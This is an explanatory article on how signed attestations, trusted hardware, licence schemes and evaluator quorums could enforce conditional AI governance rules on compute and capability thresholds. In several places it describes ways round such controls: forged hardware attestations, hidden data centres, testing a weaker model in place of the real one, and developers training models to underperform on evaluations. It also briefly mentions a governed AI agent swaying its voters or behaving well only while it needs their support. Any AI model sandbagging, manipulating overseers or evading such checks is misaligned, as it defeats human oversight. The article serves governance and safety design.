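# Trusted attestations for conditional AI governance rules

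## What conditional rules need to know, and who can tell them

A conditional AI governance rule permits, requires or blocks an action depending on some fact about an AI system. The fact may be how much computing power ("compute") a developer has used to train a model, or how the model did in a safety test. The action may be releasing more compute or launching the model to the public. The person or device that applies the rule can seldom observe the fact directly. A regulator is not in the data centre during a training run, and a chip has no record of safety tests run on other machines, so each has to rely on a signed statement from someone, or something, better placed. Such a statement is called an attestation, its signer is the attester, and the point at which the rule applies is a gate.

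*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives an early version of the idea, with an example credited to earlier work by Egan and Heim. A developer rents computers from a cloud provider and plans to deploy a model on a large scale. The provider would grant access only after the developer had submitted the results of an audit of the model, and could restrict access later if signs of a violation appeared. Regulation would set the condition and the provider would carry it out without discretion of its own, because a company that profits from renting out compute has a reason to grant too much of it. The proposal leaves open who signs the audit, how the provider checks the signature and how long the result stays valid, and much of the difficulty lies in those details.

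### The parts of a rule

An invented example makes the details easier to follow. A cluster of AI chips receives its compute in licences, signed permissions that the hardware itself checks. Each licence covers 2×10^25 operations, an operation being one elementary calculation. The next licence issues only if three conditions hold:

- (a) an attester states that the training run's total so far is below 10^26 operations;
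- (b) a named evaluator has tested the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts) with a stated hash, which is a short fingerprint of the file, and has found it below a capability threshold;
- (c) both statements are under 14 days old.

| Part of the rule | In the example |
|---|---|
| Fact | The run's total compute; the capability of one checkpoint |
| Attester | Whoever counts the operations; the named evaluator |
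| Evidence | Usage logs or hardware counters; test transcripts and scores |
| Relying party | The licence issuer, and the chips that accept its licences |
| Action | Release of another 2×10^25 operations |
| Expiry date | 14 days after each signature |

Condition (a) tests only the operations a run has already used, so a new licence can take the run past 10^26. Five full licences take a run to exactly 10^26 operations, and the issuer refuses the sixth. But a run that stands at 9.9×10^25, perhaps because part of it took place on a second cluster, still qualifies, and the new licence can carry it to 1.19×10^26. A rule meant as a hard ceiling has to test the total already used plus the operations the new licence would allow.

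Security engineers use stricter terms for the same chain. In the Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues reserve "attester" for the entity, typically a device, that produces evidence about itself. A separate verifier examines the evidence and signs a result, and the relying party decides what to do with that result. In AI governance it is more useful to let "attester" cover anyone who signs the statement the gate acts on, but the two judgements remain separate, and either can be wrong while the other is sound. The evaluator judges whether test scores amount to "below the threshold", and the issuer judges whether a statement from this evaluator, of this age and about this checkpoint, satisfies the rule.

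Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish two ways of delivering a result. In their passport model, the party under examination collects the result and presents it to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the relying party sends the evidence to the verifier and gets the result back directly. At an AI gate, a developer that presents its own results can withhold an unfavourable one, adjust the model and ask for another test. If the issuer asks the evaluator directly, it learns of the unfavourable results as well.

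### The oracle problem

Blockchain researchers have studied the gap between a rule and the fact it depends on. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers, called nodes, keep in identical copies. A smart contract is a program on that record that carries out an agreed action automatically when its conditions hold. Every node reruns the program and has to get the same answer. According to *Oracles*, a page of documentation for the blockchain Ethereum, a contract that looked up an exchange rate from an ordinary price service would produce different results on different nodes because the rate changes frequently, and the nodes could no longer agree on the state of the record. Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026) write in *Cognitive oracles* that contracts can read only the current state of the blockchain because they have to be repeatable. Information about off-chain events, meaning those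 outside the blockchain, has to arrive through an oracle, a person or service that writes outside facts onto the record.

The contract executes correctly on whatever the oracle reports, even if the report is false. In *The oracle problem and the future of DeFi*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Duley, Gambacorta and colleagues (2023) give the example of two developers whose contract moves money between them according to the temperature in a certain city. One of them bribes the oracle to report less than 10°C on a warmer day, and the contract pays him. They then suppose that the contract pays out every day for a year based on that single reading. Even if the other developer discovers the bribe at once, nobody can correct the entry or stop the payments. They argue that anyone relying on a report must trust both the competence and the intentions of whoever makes it, and that agreement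 among nodes can at best justify trust in competence.

Appointing several oracles helps protect against a single dishonest one. The sample contract in *Oracles* names three and accepts an answer once two of them, a quorum, have submitted the same value. Designers can easily overlook the opposite problem, which is oracles that don't answer. The sample contract has no deadline, so a request that receives only one answer stays open forever.

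Most AI gates, in force or proposed, use no blockchain. Sastry and colleagues describe three kinds that don't need one: access controls at a cloud provider, chip licences that a regulator periodically renews, and chips that start a workload only when several parties have signed it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what the two fields offer each other, found that as of August 2026 decentralised governance had yet to see real adoption in mainstream AI.

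Conditional AI rules, like blockchain contracts, often depend on facts they cannot establish on their own. A statute that forbids releasing a model above a capability threshold can be enforced only by officials who read filings and test reports. A cloud contract relies on the provider's meters and whatever documents the customer uploads. A chip can count its own operations, but it cannot determine what an evaluator concluded, and often it cannot even establish the date. A regulator who discovers a false report can demand a new one, revoke a permission or go to court. A chip or a contract that acts automatically has only the remedies its designers built in, so the problem is most severe for blockchain contracts.

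The kind of fact a rule requires also matters. Condition (a) requires a number, on which two honest attesters with the same logs should agree, while condition (b) requires a judgement. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind, note that ordinary smart contracts cannot assess the quality of complex AI outputs. They suggest an "AI judge", a model that reads the output and the terms and returns pass or fail. They add that the judge would itself need protection against manipulation and would have to come from an independent body that undergoes strict assessment. Esposito and colleagues built a system for a milder case, in which a classifier examines satellite images to decide whether a plot of land still has the vegetation that earns it carbon credits. A cryptographic proof guards against tampering by showing that the classifier ran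 correctly. Because a classifier can run correctly and still be wrong about the vegetation, a human jury settles the matter when a user disputes its answer. A capability threshold needs protection against both tampering and mistaken judgements, and protection against mistaken judgements is much harder to automate.

### Signatures, trusted hardware and proofs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a checkpoint without revealing the weights, and anyone who later receives the file can confirm that it is the same one. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer applies a private key to a document, and anyone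 with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. In the example, the evaluator would sign a few lines containing the checkpoint's hash, the result and the date. The signature would show only who made the statement and whether anyone has altered it since. Allen and colleagues make the same point about oracles, which can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website but not that the report was accurate.

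Remote attestation lets someone check from a distance what code a machine is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor, built so that other software on the same computer, including the operating system, can neither read nor change what runs inside it. The hardware takes a hash of the code it has loaded and signs it with a key that only the chip holds. The remote party checks that signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the program they expected. Allen and colleagues report that Nvidia's version slows a language model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7%, and a 70-billion-parameter model hardly at all. However, designers built TEEs to withstand hostile software, and a person with physical access to the memory hardware can defeat some of them. This is a problem for a compute gate, because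 the developer or cloud provider whose conduct is in question has access to the machines. Software attacks have also succeeded: a flaw known as ÆPIC Leak allowed attackers to forge attestations without physical access. An outsider also cannot rule out that a manufacturer and a spy agency have together issued valid signatures for a fake environment.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the underlying data. In the AI case, the developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which can be a hash, and then proves that a certain output came from running those weights on a certain input, without revealing the weights. In principle, a developer could use this to show that a committed model scored below some mark on a fixed test, and the verifier would have to trust only the mathematics, not a manufacturer. The obstacle is the amount of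 computation required. Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a proof for a network of about 18 million parameters took on the order of a minute on a powerful server, and they put frontier language models several orders of magnitude out of reach. Even a faster proof would establish only the model's score, not whether the test was a good one.

### Who can attest to what

Six kinds of attester appear in these proposals or follow from them. They differ at least as much in what they can observe as in how trustworthy they are.

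- The developer has nearly everything: the training logs, the weights, the internal test results and the knowledge of which checkpoint it means to release. It cannot know of capabilities that its own tests fail to bring out. It also wants the gate to open, so its unsupported word is worth least where the stakes are highest.
- The cloud provider can meter chips, hours and network traffic, and it knows who pays the bill. It ordinarily has no view of what the customer computes, and customers want assurance that it does not look. Its meter may show more than the run consumed, because the same customer also ran experiments or served other models, or less, because part of the run took place elsewhere. Condition (a) requires an upper limit on the run's total, and a single provider cannot supply one.
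- The chip can count its own operations and, if it contains a TEE, sign a statement of which code it is running. It has no information about other chips unless they report to it, and none about what the finished model can do.
- The private evaluator can question the model at length and judge the answers. It knows only the model that the developer put in front of it. If it works through a remote connection and does not hold the file, it cannot compute the hash itself and has to accept the developer's word, or a TEE's signature, that the model at the other end is the one the rule names.
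- The government institute can run the same tests and may add classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, along with legal powers to demand documents where a statute grants them. Without such powers it depends on the developer's cooperation just as a private firm does.
- The international body is for the most part hypothetical. Sastry and colleagues list one among the possible holders of a key to large training runs, and they also explore an international registry of AI chips. A registry would tell such a body who owns which hardware, and leave it ignorant of what the hardware does. For the rest it would depend on access that states grant, and military data centres are especially sensitive to disclosure.

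No single attester on this list can vouch for both (a) and (b) with much credibility, so the obvious answer is to require several signatures. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that more than one authorised person must open, and they point out two drawbacks. First, every required signer can veto beneficial projects as well as reckless ones. Second, every signer needs enough information to sign responsibly, but the details of a training run are trade secrets, and sharing them with more people makes them easier to steal.

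### Five ways an attestation fails

A false pass opens the gate when the condition does not hold. In the example, the evaluator's tests may have missed a capability, somebody may have bribed the evaluator, or a forged hardware signature may have understated the compute. In a false alarm, the attester wrongly reports that a model below the threshold has reached it, and an expensive cluster stands idle. Tightening a rule to prevent one error tends to produce more of the other.

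Silence means that no attestation arrives in time. The evaluator may be overworked, offline, in a dispute with the developer or out of business. Birkholz and colleagues list three ways their passport model can fail: the verifier can't be reached, the verifier rejects the evidence, or the relying party rejects the result. In their architecture, the relying party assumes non-compliance until it receives an acceptable result, so silence withholds permission. This default is cautious, but it lets an attester block permission by doing nothing as effectively as by objecting. A rule that grants permission on silence removes that power but gives the developer a reason to keep the attester from answering.

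Staleness is harder to detect. Suppose the cluster performs 4×10^19 operations per second, so that it uses up a licence in a little under six days. An evaluation signed on the first day is still valid when the next two licences are needed, about six and twelve days later, so a single test can release three licences in a row. A run that stood at 2×10^25 operations at the time of the test would reach 8×10^25, four times the compute, before anyone had to evaluate the model again. Condition (b) does not require the stated hash to belong to the latest checkpoint, and a limit on operations since the test would work better here than a limit in days.

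Even the 14 days are not simple to enforce, because many TEEs have no trustworthy internal clock, as Birkholz and colleagues observe. They describe three ways to establish the age of a statement: a signed timestamp from a clock that both sides trust, a fresh random number that the relying party sends and the signer must include, or markers that a third party distributes at intervals and both sides compare. They also warn that the contents of a statement may be much older than its signature. An evaluator who signs today may be reporting on tests from the spring, and the statement will still satisfy the rule unless the rule limits the age of the test as well as the signature.

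The last failure is a true statement about the wrong model. Birkholz and colleagues require a secure link between evidence and the system it describes, since otherwise someone can present evidence from a more trustworthy system in place of their own. A hash ties the evaluator's result to one exact file, so a model that has been compressed or trained for one more step counts as a different file even if it behaves almost identically. But the hash does not tie that file to a training run. In the example, condition (a) concerns a training run and condition (b) concerns a checkpoint, and neither statement establishes that the checkpoint came from that run. A developer could have a weaker model tested, accurately report the compute used for the stronger one, and technically satisfy all three conditions. The rule therefore also needs an attestation that the file with this hash is the product of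 this run, and only the developer and the hardware that did the training can make it.

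## Formal designs for gates that release compute

A signed decision can control compute without using any information about what the compute is for. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed such a scheme in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes a "soft pause" for the world's AI hardware. A year earlier, he had argued for speeding up defensive technologies. Critics replied that strong AI might be only three years away, too soon for that to help, so he set out what regulation he would support in that case. His first choice was legal liability for harm. If he became convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

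Each industrial-scale AI chip would contain a small trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international institutions. At least one of the institutions would have no military ties. The signatures would not name a particular device, so the same three would unlock every chip in the scheme.

Even if a signature names no device, the three institutions could sign in secret and give the signature only to a favoured army, whose machines would keep running while everyone else's stopped. Buterin suggests using zero-knowledge proofs and publishing on a blockchain if necessary, which addresses this problem. He doesn't work out the cryptography, but if chips accept only signatures that have appeared on a public record, anyone can copy them from it, and nobody can authorise one device without authorising the rest. The blockchain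 only makes the signatures public and supplies no outside facts. Buterin cares about this because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe from superintelligent AI, and safety laws usually exempt them.

The soft pause is durable because it requires no information about training runs. Buterin contrasts it with SB-1047, a Californian bill that would have applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek's v3 model, which he describes as advanced, cost about $6 million. Thresholds can go out of date in this way, and the only one in the soft pause is the line between industrial and consumer hardware.

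This design is imprecise because the signatures cannot distinguish a reckless training run from a weather forecast on the same type of chip, or reward a developer whose model has passed its tests. Withholding them would also stop safety evaluations on the affected hardware. The institutions would still need facts to decide when to stop signing. Buterin's trigger is evidence that an AI close to superintelligence has begun to do things that could end in catastrophe, but he does not say who would observe and report this.

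All three institutions must sign, so one late signature would stop every chip in the scheme. Suppose each signs on time in 99.9% of weeks and their failures are independent. A year requires 156 signatures, and the chance that all arrive on time is about 86%. At 99% reliability, it drops to 21%. A grace period would prevent most accidental shutdowns, but it would also delay deliberate ones. Buterin himself calls the idea a stopgap, because a computation that takes a supercomputer today may fit on a laptop five years later.

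### A gate that weighs support against objection

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) replaces the blanket decision with a formula that sets how much compute one AI system receives. The paper covers deployed agents, not training runs. It uses mechanism design, the part of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people bring about a desired result. In each period, called a generation, verified human stakeholders spend a special governance currency either to authorise the agent or to halt it. The agent holds none of this currency and cannot contribute.

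The gate does not simply add up the contributions on each side. It takes the square root of each, adds the roots and squares the sum:

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₘ)²

Here c₁ to cₘ are the individual contributions. The formula comes from quadratic funding, a method of distributing money among public projects. It gives more weight to many small contributors than to one large one. In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 units each. The square roots of their contributions add up to 10, and squaring that sum gives a supporters' total, S⁺, of 100. A single objector gives 36, so the objectors' total, S⁻, is 36. If contributions were simply added, the objector would win by 36 to 20.

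The gate's decision for the period, D, is either 1 (run) or 0 (do not run). It is 1 only if three conditions hold:

- Safe = 1, meaning that someone outside the mechanism has certified that the agent is within safe limits.
- S⁺ ≥ H⁰, a floor that requires broad support in absolute terms and not merely more support than opposition.
- S⁺ − S⁻ is at least κ_start if the agent was off in the previous period, or at least κ_halt if it was running. The start margin, κ_start, is never smaller than the halt margin, κ_halt.

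The paper fixes no values for the margins, so this example uses a start margin of 50 and a halt margin of 20. Net support is 64, so the agent starts if the other two conditions hold. In the next period, a second objector gives 4, which raises S⁻ to (6 + 2)² = 64 and lowers net support to 36. The agent continues, although 36 would be too low to start. A third objector then gives another 4, which raises S⁻ to 100 and lowers net support to zero, so the gate shuts. With a single threshold, small shifts of opinion around it would switch the agent on and off. Two margins prevent this and make restarting harder than continuing.

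The size of the budget follows from a second formula:

β = D · min(Γ, ρ(S⁺ − S⁻, μ))

β is the compute released for the period. Multiplying by D means that a closed gate releases nothing. The function ρ converts net support into compute, and Chandra and colleagues require only that it be continuous and that more support always give more compute. The parameter μ sets how generous the conversion is. A patron such as a foundation or a public computing pool might raise it to encourage well-governed agents. Γ is a safety ceiling, and the "min" selects whichever is smaller, the ceiling or the amount that support would buy.

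For example, suppose ρ multiplies net support by μ, which is 10^20 operations per unit. Net support of 64 would give 6.4×10^21 operations. If the cap Γ is 5×10^21 operations, the agent gets 5×10^21, and more supporters would not increase that amount.

The two formulas can also conflict. At the halt margin of 20, the budget is only 2×10^21. If the agent needs at least 3×10^21 to operate (h⁰ in the paper), the gate can authorise it but give it too little compute to run. Chandra and colleagues prove that this never happens if ρ(κ_halt, μ) ≥ h⁰ and the ceiling is also at least h⁰. The first condition uses the halt margin because that is the lowest net support at which the gate can be open.

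The paper also examines whether people would contribute on the side that matches their interests. If the gate stays shut, contributors get their currency back with a bonus, which is larger for those who contributed early. If it opens, the currency is spent. A person whom the agent harms therefore has no reason to contribute towards authorising it. A person who benefits will support it only if their contribution plus the possible bonus is no more than the agent is worth to them. Above that amount, they would do better to bet on the gate staying shut. By the main theorem, in the equilibrium the paper selects, the gate opens exactly when support weighted by breadth exceeds opposition by the required margin. The proof assumes that participants know one another's valuations.

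It also assumes that each contributor is a distinct person. If the objector in the example registers under three names and gives 12 under each, S⁻ becomes (3 × √12)² = 108, and the supporters' 100 is no longer enough. An outside system therefore has to attest to the contributors' identities before anyone can calculate D. Chandra and colleagues assume such a system exists and are more concerned about manipulation by the agent, which could persuade the people who decide on its budget, or behave well only as long as it needs their votes. They call this the central open problem and offer only partial remedies.

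### Facts, judgements and the safety ceiling

When D is 1, the mechanism issues a signed licence that specifies the model's identity, the budget β, the start and end of the period and the policy that applies. The chip checks the licence locally, meters the agent's use and stops it when the budget or the time runs out. The decision is slow and happens online once per period, whereas enforcement is fast and works offline. The budget must be in units that hardware can count, such as operations, tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes), running time or calls to outside tools.

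After the run, the mechanism needs to establish what happened. According to Chandra and colleagues, hardware can attest to which model ran, how much compute it used, whether it stayed inside its sandbox (an isolated environment) and whether it used only permitted tools, but not to whether the agent harmed anyone. Judging harm takes an audit, an oracle or something like a court, and the payout of the deployer's bond, among other things, depends on that judgement. The trusted adjudicator works well where outcomes are plain, such as whether an electricity grid stayed up. It is a poor fit for content moderation because people disagree about what counts as harm.

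According to the paper, authorisation needs no adjudicator of this kind, unlike the later accounting for harm, because D and β depend on the contributions, Safe and Γ, and the hardware carries out the remaining steps. This is true only if one accepts Safe and Γ as given. By the paper's definition, Γ comes from evaluations and agreed red lines, and neither the voters nor the mechanism's designer may set it. Someone still has to judge possible harm before the run, by deciding that 5×10^21 operations are safe for this agent and 5×10^22 are not.

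If the evaluators overlook a dangerous capability and certify a ceiling ten times too high, the chip will still enforce that ceiling. The ceiling protects against enthusiastic voters but not against a mistaken certifier. The model does not include the probability that the certificate is wrong or specify who issues it. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from their scope because they argue that the safety ceiling must take precedence there and that a market is the wrong instrument. For the training of a frontier model, the formula therefore depends mainly on the ceiling, which they take from outside the model.

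### Enforcing rules on the chip

Chandra and colleagues rely on hardware from a set of proposals known as flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI chip sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out pass through the guarantee processor, so it can record the work, sign statements about it and block some of it. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. Designers could also make it destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

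The owner of such a device might use it only to prove claims to others, which Petrie and colleagues consider a serious option. But a processor that can check a claim by itself can usually also enforce it as a rule. In their simplest example, the processor blocks any operation that would take a training run over a compute limit.

Evaluation rules work similarly. The ruleset states how often a model in training must undergo a given automated test. When a test is due, the processor checks for a result for the current weights. If the result is missing or shows that the model has reached a capability threshold, the processor blocks further training steps. The test can run on the device, which hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. The rule must block only training, because a chip that shut down completely could not run the required test, and the developer would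 need other hardware to get the chip running again.

Such a rule confirms that a specified test took place and what score it produced. A developer can train a model to underperform on evaluations, and Petrie and colleagues call making evaluations robust to this a very difficult open problem. A flexHEG device could perhaps verify that no such training occurred, but they doubt that it could easily do so while keeping the developer's methods private. Their co-author David Dalrymple originally proposed a chip that checks every rule automatically and reports to nobody. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably not feasible, at least at first, because malicious intent leaves no technical trace on a chip and many safety properties cannot yet be defined precisely enough for a machine to test.

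The flexHEG designers propose operating licences for conditions that the chip cannot check itself. An authority audits the developer and signs a permission for a large training run, and the permission lapses unless the authority renews it. The designers prefer this to a "stop" command because the owner controls what reaches the device and could block the command, but blocking messages would not renew a lapsed licence. However, the authority has to wait for the current licence to run out, so a decision to stop can be delayed by up to the full length of a licence. With Buterin's weekly signatures, the delay is at most a week. The flexHEG designers mention firmware updates every three months as an example, and a rule that arrived only with an update could take that long to reach every chip.

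A baseline ruleset offers a middle option between a gate that stays shut when no new licence arrives and one that opens. A device whose licence has expired could fall back on this ruleset, which would permit work on small clusters and a list of pre-approved workloads, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place. An authority that stopped signing licences could then halt frontier training without switching off everything else. However, owners would have little reason to install a stricter baseline, so an error in the first version might be permanent.

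All of this was a proposal in April 2025. Petrie and colleagues called their descriptions of the individual mechanisms rough sketches and expected strong physical security and good verification protocols to take several years. They were confident only that some variant was technically feasible.

### The signing key and the chips outside the scheme

Chandra and colleagues call a hardware-enforced budget "self-enforcing" because the same signed licence is both the decision and its enforcement. This is right in one respect, because the chip will not run a job without a licence and no court or inspector has to act. A developer can ignore a regulator's letter and go on training.

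The chip, however, checks only the signature. It has no access to the contributions and does not recalculate S⁺ − S⁻. Whoever holds the key could sign a licence after a vote to halt, or refuse one after a vote to start, and the chip would act on that choice. The paper therefore treats the key holder as the real governance authority and mentions representatives of the stakeholders, a regulator or an escrow agent as candidates. Building Γ into the hardware would stop even the key holder from releasing more than the ceiling. But Γ has to change as evaluators learn more, so someone must hold a second key to sign those changes, and that key is at least as important as the first.

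Petrie and colleagues leave open who holds the keys, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. If several governments hold keys, the most permissive one sets the standard when any one signature is enough, and the most reluctant one does when all must sign. A single authority that licenses devices individually can favour its friends, which Buterin's rule of one signature for everybody would prevent. Others will also want to check how the authority has used its power. A licence proves that someone issued it, but it is harder to prove that nobody issued one. Buterin's public record would help if chips accepted only published licences, because an empty record would then show that none was in force.

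Signatures have no effect on hardware that does not check them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes ways around the scheme. A state could secretly manufacture chips without the mechanism, a company could stockpile older chips that lawfully lack it, and someone could divert flexHEG devices to a hidden data centre and tamper with them there. The paper's countermeasures are a registry of chip factories, chips and data centres, inspectors on the production lines, and intelligence agencies that search for violations, all of which produce statements that somebody has to trust.

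Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random one in a thousand finished devices. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The chance falls below 10% for 100 devices and to 0.1% for one. Sampling is a reasonable deterrent against training a large model outside the rules, because that takes many compromised chips. But Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker may need only one to extract a finished model from the protected system.

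States would also have to join an agreement and stay in it. Petrie and colleagues concede that any state able to make chips could leave gradually by producing ones without the mechanism. In a simple game-theoretic model, they find that an agreement could be stable if the others detect a defector soon enough to keep its chance of winning the race at or below 75%, if participants put the risk of catastrophe without coordination at 10% or more, and if they do not value winning far above the existing balance of power. These conditions depend on what governments believe, so chips cannot guarantee them. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that one user called the soft pause naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting and replied that almost all proposals for dealing with strong AI are difficult.

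### The designs applied to the example rule

None of the designs was written for the invented rule of the previous section, but each could support some part of it.

| Condition | Buterin | Chandra and colleagues | Petrie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Compute below 10^26 | No | Hardware reports use; the total must enter through Safe | Yes, for work done on covered chips |
| (b) Checkpoint below the threshold | No | Only as an outside certificate | An automated score, or an evaluator's signature |
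| (c) Statements under 14 days old | Limits the age of the permission only | Limits the age of the permission only | Could count operations since the last test |

Chandra and colleagues' ceiling applies to each period separately, so with Γ at 2×10^25, six successive periods could release 1.2×10^26 operations without exceeding it. To enforce condition (a), the certifier would have to keep a running total and set Safe to 0 when the next budget would take the run over the limit.

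A flexHEG device deals with this more directly. Each guarantee processor records how much computation went into a result and attaches a signed receipt, so the run's total can follow the weights from chip to chip. A run that had already used 9.9×10^25 operations would get only the remaining 10^24, whereas the rule as written would grant it a full licence. A second cluster makes no difference if its chips are also in the scheme. If they aren't, the developer might bring in their results disguised as training data, a problem that Petrie and colleagues consider unsolved but probably solvable. They also describe how a developer could stay under the limit without concealment, by training several smaller networks and then joining them into one system. They expect this to reduce performance somewhat, and suggest setting the limits lower to allow for it.

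The receipts would also stop a developer from having a weaker model tested in place of the real one. The processor that handled the last training step can sign a statement that the file with a given hash came from a given run, so that the evaluator's result applies to the right model. The chip can compare an automated score with a threshold, or check that the named evaluator signed the result. In all of these designs, the evaluator still has to judge whether a score below the threshold means that the model lacks the capability.

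For condition (c), the weekly signatures and the licence period both limit how old a permission can be, but not how old the tests behind it can be. A flexHEG rule could require a new evaluation after every 2×10^25 operations, and the device would need a counter but no clock to enforce it. A run tested at 2×10^25 operations would then have to stop at 4×10^25, rather than at 8×10^25 as in the earlier example, until someone tested the model again.

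## Models of wrong, missing and withdrawn attestations

Every gate in the previous section depends on someone's signature, which may be wrong or may never arrive. Requiring several signatures protects against wrong ones but makes missing ones a bigger problem. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate the size of this tradeoff.

Suppose that an evaluator testing a dangerous model wrongly signs a pass in 10% of cases, gives no answer in 10% and correctly refuses in the other 80%. When the model is safe, the evaluator signs in 90% of cases and gives no answer in 10%. Suppose also that the evaluators' errors and silences are independent of one another.

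| Signatures required | Dangerous models passed | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |

If a rule requires attestations from all three of three evaluators, a dangerous model passes only if all three err, but one evaluator's silence blocks a safe model. If the rule requires attestations from any three of five, a dangerous model passes only if at least three evaluators err, and a safe model is blocked only if at least three are silent, so the rate of each failure is about 0.9%.

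This result depends heavily on the evaluators' errors being independent. A shared fault could make all five sign wrongly, for example if they all use a test on which the developer has trained the model to underperform. If such a fault has a 2% chance of occurring, the false-pass rate for 3 of 5 becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086, or about 2.8%. Using 21 evaluators with a quorum of 11 nearly eliminates false passes from independent errors, but the shared fault keeps the rate at 2.0%. The rate falls further, to 1.4%, if three of the original five instead switch to tests of their own, so that the fault reaches only two.

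### Faults that attesters share

Reliability engineers have a standard model of this problem, which Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply to audits of AI agents. Let γ be the chance that a shared component, such as the same underlying model, makes every auditor miss a fault. Let q be the chance that a single auditor misses it for reasons of its own. The chance that it escapes k auditors is then

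γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

The second term shrinks quickly as k grows, but γ stays constant. One auditor who shares nothing with the system under audit can therefore be worth more than any number of auditors who share something with it.

The size of γ is hard to establish. From published data on how often pairs of AI judges err together, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that it could be as high as 4.6% when each auditor misses 10% of faults. But the same data fit a model with no shared component, in which some faults are simply harder to find than others. In that model, nine auditors all miss a fault 0.94% of the time, compared with 4.64% in the model with the shared component. Distinguishing between the two models would require measuring how often three or more auditors fail together.

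There is good evidence that supposedly independent systems tend to fail together. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote versions of the same software, yet the versions tended to fail together. It concludes that designers should measure diversity rather than assume it. Language models used as judges have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine carried as much information as 2.18 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Both papers calculate the equivalent number of independent judges as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. These judges were grading text, so the correlation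 among organisations that test frontier models could be higher or lower.

Hiring evaluators who use different AI models may not help if they all look at the same evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three reviewers, two of whom had to approve an action, and planted a fault in the evidence they shared. The reviewers approved an unsafe action in 97.3% of runs when they had the same model label and in 96.8% when the labels differed. Giving them separate routes to the evidence cut the rate to 6.72%, and also requiring all three to approve cut it to 0.11%. The way faults spread was built into the simulation, so the results illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is. For an AI gate, separate routes would mean that evaluators write their own tests and obtain the checkpoint independently.

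The voting rule also affects how many bad answers a panel approves. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of the machinery for payments between AI agents, had language models approve or reject 120 answers that people had rated for helpfulness. People had rated 72 of the answers too low to pass, and a model from the Qwen family approved 19 of those. When a Gemma model also had to approve, 17 still passed, and the other two failed only because Gemma didn't return a usable vote. With a third model added, the panel approved 13 of the bad answers when all three had to agree and 34 when two were enough.

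### Bonds and bribes

The discussion so far has assumed that attesters are honest. A bond is meant to keep them honest by requiring each attester to deposit money, which it forfeits if someone proves that it signed a false attestation. An attester still profits from taking a bribe if the bribe is larger than the chance of being caught multiplied by what it would lose.

Suppose a small evaluator posts a bond of $1 million and thinks a false pass has a 20% chance of costing it the bond. Its expected loss is $200,000, so any larger bribe leaves it better off on average. If three such evaluators have to sign, a developer can bribe all three for a little over $600,000, while an early release of a leading model might be worth $100 million to it.

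According to Sun and colleagues, deterring an attacker who stands to gain g requires each bond to exceed g/(tq), where t is the number of signatures required and q is the chance that a false signature leads to a penalty. In the example, each evaluator would have to post $167 million. Requiring five signatures lowers this to $100 million each, but the total remains $500 million because it depends only on g and q. Raising the chance of a penalty from 20% to 80% cuts the total to $125 million. Money spent on catching false statements is therefore likely to do more to deter attacks than larger bonds, which would also exclude small evaluators. An evaluator with a reputation also risks losing future contracts, but a new one has almost nothing at stake besides its bond.

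The formula also assumes that somebody can prove the statement false; if q is zero, no bond is large enough. According to *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024), a protocol can confiscate a deposit only for misconduct that leaves a publicly checkable proof. The usual example is signing two conflicting records, and *STAKESURE* (2024) also concentrates on violations of that kind. An evaluator who signed two contradictory results for the same checkpoint and test would leave such a proof, but one who ran the tests carelessly or took money to stay silent would not. Sun and colleagues add that a record of an approval can look the same whether the approved work was good or bad. An AI rule that relies on bonds would have to make evaluators keep their transcripts, tied to the checkpoint's hash and to the pass mark.

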